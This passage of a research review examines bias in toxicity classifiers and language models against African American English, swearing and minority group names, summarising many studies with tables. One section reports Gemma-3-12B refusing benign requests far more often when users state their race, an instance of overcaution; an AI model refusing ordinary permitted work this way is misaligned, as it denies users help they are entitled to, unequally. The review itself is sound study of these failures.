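| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson set | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson set | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta set | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta set | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

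The only label given less often to African American English tweets was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy set, which the classifier gave to fewer than 1% of tweets in either group. These figures are shares of all tweets, not error rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were offensive.

The five teams used very different annotators. Crowd workers labelled the Davidson and Founta sets, Golbeck's team labelled its own, and Waseem recruited feminist and anti-racism activists for his second set. The classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones, so the annotators' expertise on discrimination did not prevent the gap. Davidson and colleagues also note that 48% of Founta's workers were in Venezuela and that nobody had checked how well they understood English, let alone AAE.

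The way the teams collected tweets is a second cause, separate from the labelling. They searched for Hatebase terms, some of which are common in everyday AAE. The search therefore brought in many AAE tweets, nearly all of which contained a word that annotators were likely to mark as offensive. A classifier trained on this data is given very few examples of AAE without such words.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

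*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the annotators of the Founta set saw only the text of each tweet, without the profile or surrounding conversation. An annotator who doesn't know who is speaking may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. Sap and colleagues tested this with new annotators and 1,351 tweets from the two sets. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and the dialect the estimator had assigned to it, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Everyone said whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

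| What annotators saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to them |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the top row are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. Because the three groups judged the same tweets, differences in content can't explain the result. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that some of the original labels were mistakes, or at least that the annotators would have withdrawn them if they had known more.

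But besides learning the dialect, annotators in the second and third groups read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, and that the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE. The third group's worked examples included posts by Black authors that contained such words and were already marked as not toxic. Some annotators may have followed these hints. Others may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. The experiment shows that better instructions change the labels, but not how much of the change came from knowing the dialect.

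### Which annotators object to AAE

About three quarters of the annotators in that experiment were white, but a later study only partly supports blaming the labels on white annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate fifteen posts, five of which were in AAE and contained no vulgar words. White and Black raters did not differ in how offensive they found those five.

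Raters who agreed more with racist statements were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist and much less likely to call the anti-Black posts racist. The correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was 0.09 for the AAE posts and −0.57 for the anti-Black ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the two findings together as if they were comparable in size.

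In a second test, with 571 posts, many of the AAE posts could also contain swear words or slurs. Conservative and traditionalist raters did find AAE more offensive in this test. But raters with the same attitudes had also given higher scores to swearing in non-AAE posts, so they may have been reacting more to the swearing than to the dialect.

An annotator's race seems to matter more for posts about Black people than for posts in AAE. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from other groups rated content aimed at Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did.

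### Grammar or swear words

If annotators and classifiers react mainly to swearing, AAE grammar alone should make little difference. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested this with two classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained one on the Davidson set and the other on part of the Founta set, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that the estimator had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE.

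To test word choice, they took about 6,000 of these tweets that contained swear words and used software to replace those words with milder ones of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word ending in "-a". The share the Davidson classifier labelled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%. The share the Founta classifier labelled abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%, and the share it labelled hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and broadly confirmed it, but found that the size of the drop depended on how they replaced the words.

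To test grammar, Harris and colleagues listed typical AAE phrases in four categories, such as "they be" for habitual "be" and "can't nobody" for negative concord. The Davidson classifier flagged 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets as offensive, and between 25.4% and 28.7% of tweets with a listed phrase, depending on the category. The Founta classifier's "abusive" rates also varied little.

The result for word choice is convincing, but the one for grammar is weaker than it looks. All the tweets were in AAE, so the paper compares AAE tweets that contain a listed phrase with AAE tweets in general, many of which will have other AAE features. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show what would happen if someone rewrote the same sentence in SAE. One of the four categories also had only 138 tweets.

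After the tweets were reworded to remove swearing, the Davidson classifier still called 64.1% of them offensive, more than twice the rate for AAE tweets overall. Some swearing survived the rewording. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Even if the classifier flagged all of the other 22%, it would still have flagged more than half of the successfully reworded tweets. People who swear may also be angrier or ruder in other ways, or the classifier may have learned to react to the words that usually accompany swearing in AAE.

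### Could the labels be right?

The labels may, however, reflect a real difference between the tweets. If AAE tweets contain more swearing, annotators who mark them as offensive more often may just be following instructions. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect and said in a footnote that they had not tested this. Vocabulary did differ in the data that Davidson and colleagues used, where the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b***h" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Some of this difference may come from the estimator, which uses word frequencies to identify Black-aligned tweets.

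Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. With the n-word, the Davidson classifier labelled almost every tweet in both groups either hateful or offensive, and was slightly less likely to choose "hateful" for Black-aligned tweets (58% against 65%). Davidson and colleagues say the disparities tend to persist in this test, which is true for some labels. With "b***h", for example, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets hateful, against 2.7% of white-aligned ones. But for the Davidson classifier, the gap in the total share of tweets flagged nearly disappears when both groups use the same word.

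Even so, these two words can't account for most of the original gap. The Davidson classifier labelled 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of about 14 percentage points. The two words appeared in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets and at least 0.5% of white-aligned ones, so they can explain no more than about 3.5 of those points. Other swear words must explain some of the rest, but the study did not measure how much.

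Sap and colleagues removed one word at a time from the data and recalculated the correlations. Removing the n-word ending in "-a" and its plural lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta set from 0.14 to 0.05, so that word accounted for most of the link. The larger correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38. No single word explains that correlation, but swear words together could. Topics could also contribute. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that some topics in the Founta set were both strongly associated with AAE and unusually likely to be labelled abusive.

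In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, two versions of Detoxify and three programs that rate how positive or negative a text is. After controlling for grammar and the kinds of words in each text, they found that texts with more expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech tended to get worse scores. Excluding every text that contained any of 363 swear words made no statistical difference.

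That does not settle the matter, because the dictionary identifies AAE poorly. In the study's recorded interviews, white speakers from Ohio averaged 0.97 of the "African American" expressions per sentence and Black speakers averaged 0.96. A pair of sentences in the same paper is more direct evidence. Detoxify gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a toxicity of 0.76, although neither contains a swear word. But this is one hand-picked pair, and the higher score may be due to an unusual spelling that looks a little like an obscenity.

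So swearing explains a good part of the gap, though these studies cannot establish exactly how much is left. Whether the part due to swearing is an error depends on the forum's rule. Harris and colleagues describe the Davidson set as labelling any text with profanity "offensive", whether or not it hurts anyone. A forum that bans all swearing could defend those labels, but one that wants to remove insults and hate could not, because a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday" contains profanity without insulting anyone.

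Measuring the remainder would require a collection of posts by AAE speakers, labelled by annotators who understand the dialect. Harris and colleagues found no such collection in 2022 and called for one. Using language models to label the posts is unlikely to remove the bias, since 18 of the 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated AAE texts as more toxic than SAE ones.

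## How current language models treat African American English

A large language model can treat speakers of AAE unfairly in several ways. It may label a harmless AAE post "offensive" or "hateful". When asked to describe the author, it may call them lazy or stupid because of the dialect. It may also refuse to answer when an AAE speaker asks for help. Strictly speaking, only the wrongful label is a moderation error. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, with mixed results.

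### Wrongful labels

Some sites still run small classifiers that predate the current language models, such as toxic-bert, a BERT model trained on Jigsaw's comments. For the benchmark in *How AI Fails*, Subhojit Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 SAE tweets, selected with Blodgett's estimator and the usual 80% cut-off. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the SAE tweets.

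The gap was much wider for "identity hate", where AAE tweets averaged 0.046, about nine times the 0.005 average for the comparison tweets. With an average that low, at most about 9% of the AAE tweets can have scored above 0.5. The median toxicity score for AAE was around 0.05. Most AAE tweets would therefore pass at ordinary thresholds, and the difference comes from a minority with high scores.

In Ghimire's plot, the false positive rate is higher for AAE than for SAE at every threshold between the extremes. He calculated it by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which he acknowledges is not strictly true. The two sets also contain different tweets rather than the same messages in two dialects. The AAE set scored more than twice as high for obscenity, so it probably contained more swearing. A site using toxic-bert would flag more AAE tweets than SAE tweets, but we can't tell from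 the benchmark how many of those flags would be wrong.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested general language models by changing the apparent speaker of a sentence. They took 3,000 sentences from online forums, 600 of them hateful, and made two versions of each. One version put "The African-American person said" in front of the sentence, and the other was rewritten in an AAE style by a small model, Llama-3-8B. They did the same for British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean speakers. Four models then labelled every version "hateful" or "not hateful". The table shows how often the label differed from the original sentence's label.

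| Model | African-American speaker named | AAE-style rewrite | British speaker named | British-style rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Adding a dialect can change a model's verdict in either direction, so not every change is a wrongful flag. When the models first labelled a sentence "not hateful", the African-American and Jamaican versions were more likely than the others to become "hateful". But GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B mostly kept their "not hateful" verdicts, and most of the models often changed their verdicts on hateful sentences to "not hateful". In the two stronger models, adding a dialect seems to have let hate through more than it caused wrongful flags.

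Prejudice against AAE can't fully explain the changed verdicts, since the British rewrites changed more of them than the AAE rewrites did in three of the four models. Some rewrites also changed the content. Llama-3-8B turned "I would put it back in after the procedure" into a much longer sentence in exaggerated dialect spelling and added a complaint about having no time for mess. It then labelled its own rewrite hateful. In a British rewrite, a threat to shoot children became a "bashing", and the verdict changed to "not hateful".

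Of the 15,000 rewrites by Llama-3-8B, 372 were actually refusals to produce offensive content. A classifier should label such a refusal "not hateful". If all of the refusals came from hateful sentences and the researchers kept them in the data, they would account for about a quarter of GPT-4-turbo's changed labels. The experiment shows that these models' labels were unstable, but it's weak evidence about how they treat real AAE.

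Nearly all the models in the 2026 annotation study mentioned in the previous section gave AAE texts higher toxicity ratings. But a higher rating is a wrongful label only if the text is harmless and the rating is high enough to trigger a flag.

### Anger where AAE speakers see none

The closest thing to a reliable false positive rate is for anger rather than offence. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014 and measured how densely each one used AAE features, such as habitual "be" and a missing "is". Annotators marked the emotions in 875 of the tweets. For tweets with many AAE features, the researchers used only the judgements of three African American annotators who speak AAE.

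By that standard, GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger in AAE-heavy tweets more than twice as often as in the others. SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based emotion detector, had a false positive rate of 60% on AAE-heavy tweets and 25% on the rest. Different annotators labelled the two groups of tweets, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. The AAE-speaking annotators generally found more emotion in the tweets than the other annotators, which should have made wrongful detections of anger less common.

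Features that involve swearing, such as "ass" added to an adjective for emphasis, influenced the models and the annotators who did not speak AAE more than they influenced the AAE-speaking annotators. The models therefore made much the same mistake as the human labellers described in the previous section. A model that labels a friendly post as angry may also be more likely to flag it as offensive, but Dorn and colleagues did not test that.

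Sentiment tests, which measure whether a text is positive or negative, provide only indirect evidence about wrongful flags, because a post doesn't break moderation rules just by being negative. In *NLP Bias and African American English*, Roy and Javed (2025) used Blodgett's tweets to compare two older sentiment tools, VADER and RoBERTa, with the newer models GPT-OSS and Gemma. They tested whether these systems consistently misread AAE, for example by treating neutral or positive posts as negative.

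These studies give no direct evidence of how often the strongest models of 2026 label harmless AAE posts offensive or hateful. The nearest figures come from GPT-4-turbo, anger-detection models and a BERT-based classifier, and none of them shows that the problem has gone away.

### Stereotypes about the speaker

There is more evidence on stereotypes, much of it from a method that Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King applied to language models in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched guise, an experiment from the 1960s in which listeners hear recordings in different accents or dialects and rate each speaker's character. The researchers gave models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, short texts in AAE and SAE and asked them to describe someone who says this. All the models produced overwhelmingly negative stereotypes of AAE speakers, according to the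 University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy" among the words the models used.

The method compares probabilities, so it can detect an association even if the model never outputs the word. For example, if a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version of a sentence and 1% after the SAE version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A positive average of these logarithms over many pairs means that the model associates the word with AAE, a negative average means that it associates the word with SAE, and zero means no difference.

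The results looked much better when the prompts mentioned race openly. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) summarise the paper and note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans in sanitised or uniformly positive terms but still made negative associations with the dialect. Developers had trained both models on human feedback, which apparently taught them to avoid insulting a named group without removing their negative associations with its dialect.

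In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with somewhat newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini). They used 2,019 real AAE tweets, each with an SAE version written by a crowd worker. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits in opposite pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity.

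The researchers measured the gap between the dialects with Cohen's d, the average difference in rating divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For example, if the SAE versions score 0.4 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.8, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated each tweet separately, all three favoured the SAE versions, mostly by small or medium amounts. The effect size (d) was between about 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. The gaps mostly grew when both versions appeared in the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by about half, and its gap became large for every trait except determination.

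The widest gaps in the separate ratings were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, traits that nearly describe the language itself. A crowd worker who turns a tweet into SAE may also tidy the spelling or drop a swear word, and a model could reasonably rate the result as more articulate or more polite. A difference in intelligence ratings is harder to defend when the two tweets have the same meaning.

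The separate ratings are more relevant to moderation because a moderation system usually judges one post at a time. The side-by-side result matters more if a model has to rank posts, for example to decide which ones a human moderator should review first.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. They report that this increased the bias, whereas Hofmann's team found that openly naming a race brought out more positive descriptions. The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Kondapally's team named a dialect rather than a race. The labels also increased the bias mainly when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated tweets side by side, and reduced it when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated tweets separately.

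Models in all these tests might be reacting to unusual spelling rather than to dialect. A study of German dialects checked this by adding artificial noise to Standard German texts, and the models still judged the dialect versions more harshly, according to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025). Larger models in the same family also showed stronger bias. In the test by Malik and colleagues, however, the larger Llama model changed its hate verdicts less often after a dialect rewrite. A model can thus give stable verdicts on hate speech and still produce strong stereotypes about speakers.

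### Race or prestige

AAE differs from SAE in both its association with Black speakers and its social prestige, so comparing the two can't separate prejudice about race from prejudice about "bad English". *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie University, 2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to separate them by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. If only race mattered, models should treat both Nigerian varieties much as they treat AAE. If only prestige mattered, they should treat Nigerian Standard English better than Pidgin.

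Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. To test whether bias changes as the relationship gets closer, they had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They measured how strongly each model relied on words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "corrupt", producing more than half a million scores. They found that the models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

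Orji argues that, because the meanings match, any difference must come from the dialect. But dialect also affects how formal a message sounds, and a model could treat an informal message from a prospective tenant as a sign of carelessness. That would still be unfair to someone who writes that way every day. The experiment also concerned housing and did not test whether the same models would call the sentences offensive.

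### Why the bias persists

The bias seems to enter at several points, so developers can't easily remove it by fixing just one. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) traces performance gaps between dialects through the whole process of building and running a model, from splitting text into units to producing the final output. The models recognised that matched SAE and dialect texts had the same meaning, so a simple failure to understand the dialect is not the main explanation.

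One source of bias against African American English (AAE) is training data. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it. Another source is the reward model, a program that scores possible answers during training so that the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, compared how reward models handle paired AAE and mainstream English texts. Haq and Saldías report that accuracy dropped by 4% on average for AAE, and that the reward models often scored AAE texts lower. A language model trained on such scores would learn to move away from AAE even if nobody intended it.

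### Refusals

Haq and Saldías tested whether a model is less willing to help someone who writes in AAE or says he is Black. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two open-weight models to respond in one sentence. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." Others had no biography but gave the instruction in SAE, an AAE style or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

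Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the results on refusals concern only Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table is based on 2,201 responses in each row.

| Prompt | Share refused | Refusals that stated a policy or inability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE instruction, no biography | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE-style instruction, no biography | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish instruction, no biography | 0.8% | 2 |
| SAE instruction, White biography | 20.7% | 15 |
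| SAE instruction, Black biography | 28.9% | 7 |
| SAE instruction, Singaporean biography | 18.8% | 6 |

The paper concludes that stating an identity raises refusals while dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that reduces them almost to zero. The table supports the conclusion about identity, since the Black and White biographies differ by a single word and the Black one led to 182 more refusals. But the AAE-style instruction led to 19 more refusals than the plain SAE instruction, not fewer, and that difference could easily be chance.

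The apparent drop in refusals comes from how the paper groups its prompts. It counts every prompt without a biography as "implicit", including the one in plain Standard American English (SAE), and compares that group with the prompts that have a biography. The implicit group had far fewer refusals because its prompts had no biography. Only Singlish did clearly better than plain SAE.

Most of these refusals also had little to do with safety. Nearly 98% were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which is understandable given half a sentence. Haq and Saldías count them as refusals because the user gets no answer and has to ask again. They also point out that the same fragment often got an answer under one biography and not under another. That is a fair argument about unequal service, but it doesn't show that safety training caused the difference. The few explicit refusals were more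 common with the White biography than with the Black one.

In these results, the effect of writing in AAE or stating one's race depends on the model's task, so models don't always treat people worse when they write in AAE. Gemma-3-12B was about as willing to answer an AAE-style instruction as an SAE one, but it refused more often when the user stated his race. In Hofmann's experiments, stating the race brought out positive descriptions, while the dialect brought out negative ones. A good result on one of these tests is therefore no reason to expect a good result on another. The refusal result is also limited because the AAE in that experiment consisted of one artificial sentence, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

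Refusals can also interfere with moderation. Malik and colleagues tried to include Llama Guard in their experiment but could not analyse its results because it returned refusals.

### Where the AAE text comes from

That artificial sentence is an example of a problem across the field. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers need the same message in AAE and SAE, but people rarely write a message in both, and each way of getting such pairs can distort the result.

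| AAE text | Example | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Real tweets in both dialects, not paired | *How AI Fails* | Topics and swearing differ as well as dialect |
| Real AAE tweets with SAE versions by people | Kondapally and colleagues | The SAE version may be tidier or more polite |
| Real AAE tweets with SAE versions by a model | *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | The model may misread the tweet |
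| SAE converted by fixed rules | Several older benchmarks | Grammar changes, but vocabulary and spelling may not |
| AAE imitated by a model | Malik and colleagues | Caricature and added content |

A fixed rule for converting text to African American English (AAE) might turn "She is working late" into "She working late". This helps test one grammatical feature, but real posts combine several features with slang and spellings that reflect pronunciation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found that converted AAE, whether made by rules or by a model, understates the effects of the real dialect.

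Language models can also exaggerate AAE when they imitate it. In the same 2026 paper, three native AAE speakers read language models' continuations of 200 AAE passages and flagged 35.2% of the ordinary ones as exaggerated. If a hate speech test used such text, a model might react to the exaggeration, and the result would overstate the bias that real AAE speakers face.

The models in that study were poor at staying in AAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The "silent correction" in the study's title refers to this shift to SAE. All six models gave SAE continuations a higher probability on average, even after AAE text. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", produced the strongest preference for SAE in every model. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly favoured AAE continuations when it had to choose between the two.

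To avoid artificial AAE, the researchers started from 17,479 real AAE tweets. They had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into SAE and then translate the result back into AAE. Six models labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. If a model gives both AAE versions the same label but the SAE version a different one, dialect becomes a more likely cause of the difference, and meaning lost in translation a less likely one. Among tweets whose two AAE labels matched, the SAE label differed for 13% to 48%, depending on the model.

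The upper end of that range is weaker evidence of a dialect effect than the lower end. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1-70B, the model with 48%, gave the two AAE versions the same label only about half the time. It was nearly as inconsistent between the two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE, so much of its 48% may be general unreliability. Gemma-3-27B gave the two AAE versions the same label about 97% of the time, so its 13% is better evidence. The four models that labelled the AAE versions consistently ranged from 13% to 21%.

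## Swear words and group names as misleading cues

Like dialect, swear words and the names of minority groups can mislead a moderation system, and they can do so in any variety of English. A system that relies on them may wrongly flag "I'm so f***ing proud of my gay son."

### How a word comes to stand in for hate

If nearly every training sentence with a certain word is hateful, a classifier can predict the label from that word alone and gains little from learning what the rest of the sentence means.

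HateXplain, the data set of mostly explicit hate described earlier, is an extreme case. Hartmann and colleagues found that it has 4,140 sentences containing a neutral word for Muslims or their religion, and that annotators labelled 97% of them as hate speech. A rule that flagged every such sentence would be right 97% of the time on this data, but on a forum where only 5% of the posts that mention Muslims are hateful (an invented figure), 95% of its flags would be wrong.

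Swear words become cues in a similar way, and sometimes the labels make it worse. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) points out that under strict profanity labels, "This idea is f**king cool" may count as unsafe. Leaving offensive but non-hateful text out of the training data doesn't help either. Kim (2025) trained a classifier this way, and it seemed to work well until the test included such text, when its results collapsed. Rude wording had probably been enough to separate the hateful training texts from the clean ones.

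*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, calls this problem the keyword shortcut. The model's developers write pairs of texts that share a topic and wording but differ in intent. Researchers can measure the shortcut by changing a single word in a text while keeping its meaning.

### Four combinations of wording and meaning

Posts fall into four kinds, depending on whether their wording is profane or clean and whether their meaning is hateful or harmless. The late-train example with a swear word comes from a study described below, and the other examples are invented.

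| Wording | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Profane | "Those f***ing immigrants are all thieves." | "The f***ing train is late again." |
| Clean | "Families of that religion don't belong in our town." | "The train is late again." |

A system that flags any text containing a swear word will get the first immigrant example and the clean train example right. It will wrongly flag the commuter's swearing and miss the politely worded call for exclusion.

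Overall accuracy can hide a system's reliance on swear words. Suppose a test set has 450 posts that are hateful and profane, 450 that are harmless and clean, 50 that are harmless but profane, and 50 that are hateful but clean. A system that labels every profane post hateful and every clean post harmless scores 90%, but it is wrong about every post in the two small groups.

AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming platform Twitch, appears to rely heavily on profanity as a sign of hate. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it more than 107,000 comments on private test channels, with its discrimination filters at the strictest setting. It caught only 22% of the hateful comments, and 89.8% of those it missed contained no profanity. On DynaHate, a data set designed to fool hate classifiers, nearly 73% of the comments it wrongly flagged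 contained profanity.

The team then took 110 hateful comments without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod caught all the new versions. They are more abusive, so flagging them was right, but the originals were hateful too. Twitch says only that AutoMod uses machine learning, so the result may not apply to large language models.

### Masking and adding swear words

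In *Profanity as a cue* (2026), Ye, Song and colleagues ran the four-way test on the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 in two sizes, Gemma 3 12B and the guard model Llama Guard 3, with Perspective for comparison. The English data came from HateCheck, a 2021 suite of 3,728 short test cases, each built to test one ability of a hate speech detector. All the models had to decide whether a text was hateful, not whether it was rude.

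The researchers first replaced one swear word in each profane sentence with a blank. Accuracy on the harmless sentences rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. The blank barely changes the meaning of a sentence like the one about the train, so the swear word itself must have caused most of the wrongful flags.

Accuracy on the hateful profane sentences fell for every model, most of all for Perspective, but this result is harder to interpret. The paper's table of selection rules seems to have its rows in the wrong order, but on the only sensible reading, this group includes sentences whose hateful element is a slur. If the slur in "You are a [slur]" is masked, the sentence may no longer be hateful, and a model would then be right not to flag it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking changed the meaning of some sentences.

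In a second version, the label "profanity" replaced the swear word. The drop in accuracy on hateful sentences was much smaller, and Qwen 3 8B improved slightly. An indication that the sentence had contained a swear word was apparently enough for the models, without the exact word.

The third test added a general swear word to the end of clean sentences. The language models' accuracy changed little on hateful sentences but fell a lot on harmless ones. Some of these errors are understandable, because HateCheck has many harmless sentences about minorities, and "My neighbour is Muslim. F***." could be read as a complaint.

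The drop was larger for models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) than for those with 8 billion. Asking for brief reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem in the larger models but often worsened it in the smaller ones. The reasoning prompt told the models to check for profanity first, which may have increased the weight they gave to the cue being tested.

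The paper shows the HateCheck results only as bar charts, but it gives exact figures for a second data set, REACT. REACT contains posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans about groups such as LGBTQ people and war victims. The table shows average error rates when the prompt contained no examples. The last row shows how often two human annotators disagreed.

| System | Hateful, clean: missed | Hateful, profane: missed | Harmless, clean: flagged | Harmless, profane: flagged |
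|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 87% | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 19% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36% | 20% | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 26% | 10% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42% | 20% | 3% | 23% |
| Human disagreement | 8% | 5% | 4% | 14% |

As predicted, every language model flagged harmless posts more often when they contained swear words, at rates of 8% to 23% compared with 2% or 3% for those without. Every model also missed hateful posts far more often when they contained no swear words. Perspective wrongly flagged few posts, mainly because it flagged few posts of any kind.

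People also found harmless swearing hard to judge, with annotators disagreeing at a rate of 14%. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen model had error rates below 14%, so it would be unfair to say they failed on these posts. The models failed more clearly on cleanly worded hate, missing 23% to 43% of it, while the annotators disagreed about only 8%.

Ye and colleagues single out Llama Guard 3 as the most robust model. It was the best at allowing harmless profanity on HateCheck but tied for worst on REACT. Its HateCheck result may depend on the text being in English, or on the dataset's short, simple sentences.

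### Neutral news about a minority

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) removed every profane text before testing three models that are now long out of date, so swear words can't explain the models' wrongful flags. The test texts, half of them hateful and half harmless, came from Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, three collections of implied hate. The table gives the false positive rates implied by the paper's precision and recall for yes-or-no answers.

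| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 46% | 18% | 5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The paper's main example of a harmless text that could confuse the models is the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports an attack on members of a minority without expressing hostility towards them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models reacted to a minority being mentioned alongside a sensitive subject such as vandalism. The harmless texts in ToxiGen lack that combination. One mentions Muslims, but in a sentence about nineteenth-century migration.

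This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the three collections differ in many other ways. Nobody swapped "black women" for "a family" in the headline to see if the verdict changed. The wording of the question also mattered. When Mixtral had to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", it called every SBIC text hateful. When it also had to name the target of the hate, it wrongly flagged only about 21% of the harmless texts. The texts were the same each time, so their subjects can't be the whole cause.

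A site could tolerate such errors if the models were less confident when they were wrong, because it could send the low-confidence cases to a person. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, checking how often it gave the same answer to varied prompts, and reading the probability it assigned to its answer.

None of these measures worked well. Each stayed within a narrow range whether the texts were easy or hard. On Latent Hatred, LLaMA-2 mostly gave its answers a probability above 90%, although roughly a third of them were wrong. Even the best measure scored a correct answer above a wrong one only about 64% to 67% of the time on that data, where guessing would give 50%. Mixtral's stated percentages were no better than guessing on any of the three collections.

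The models' stated confidence was more cautious, mostly between 70% and 80% on the harder texts. But the prompt included six sample answers with confidences from 60% to 90%, which the models may have copied. The more recent *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (2026) reports that models detecting hate speech were so consistently overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable.

### Harmless comments without offensive terms

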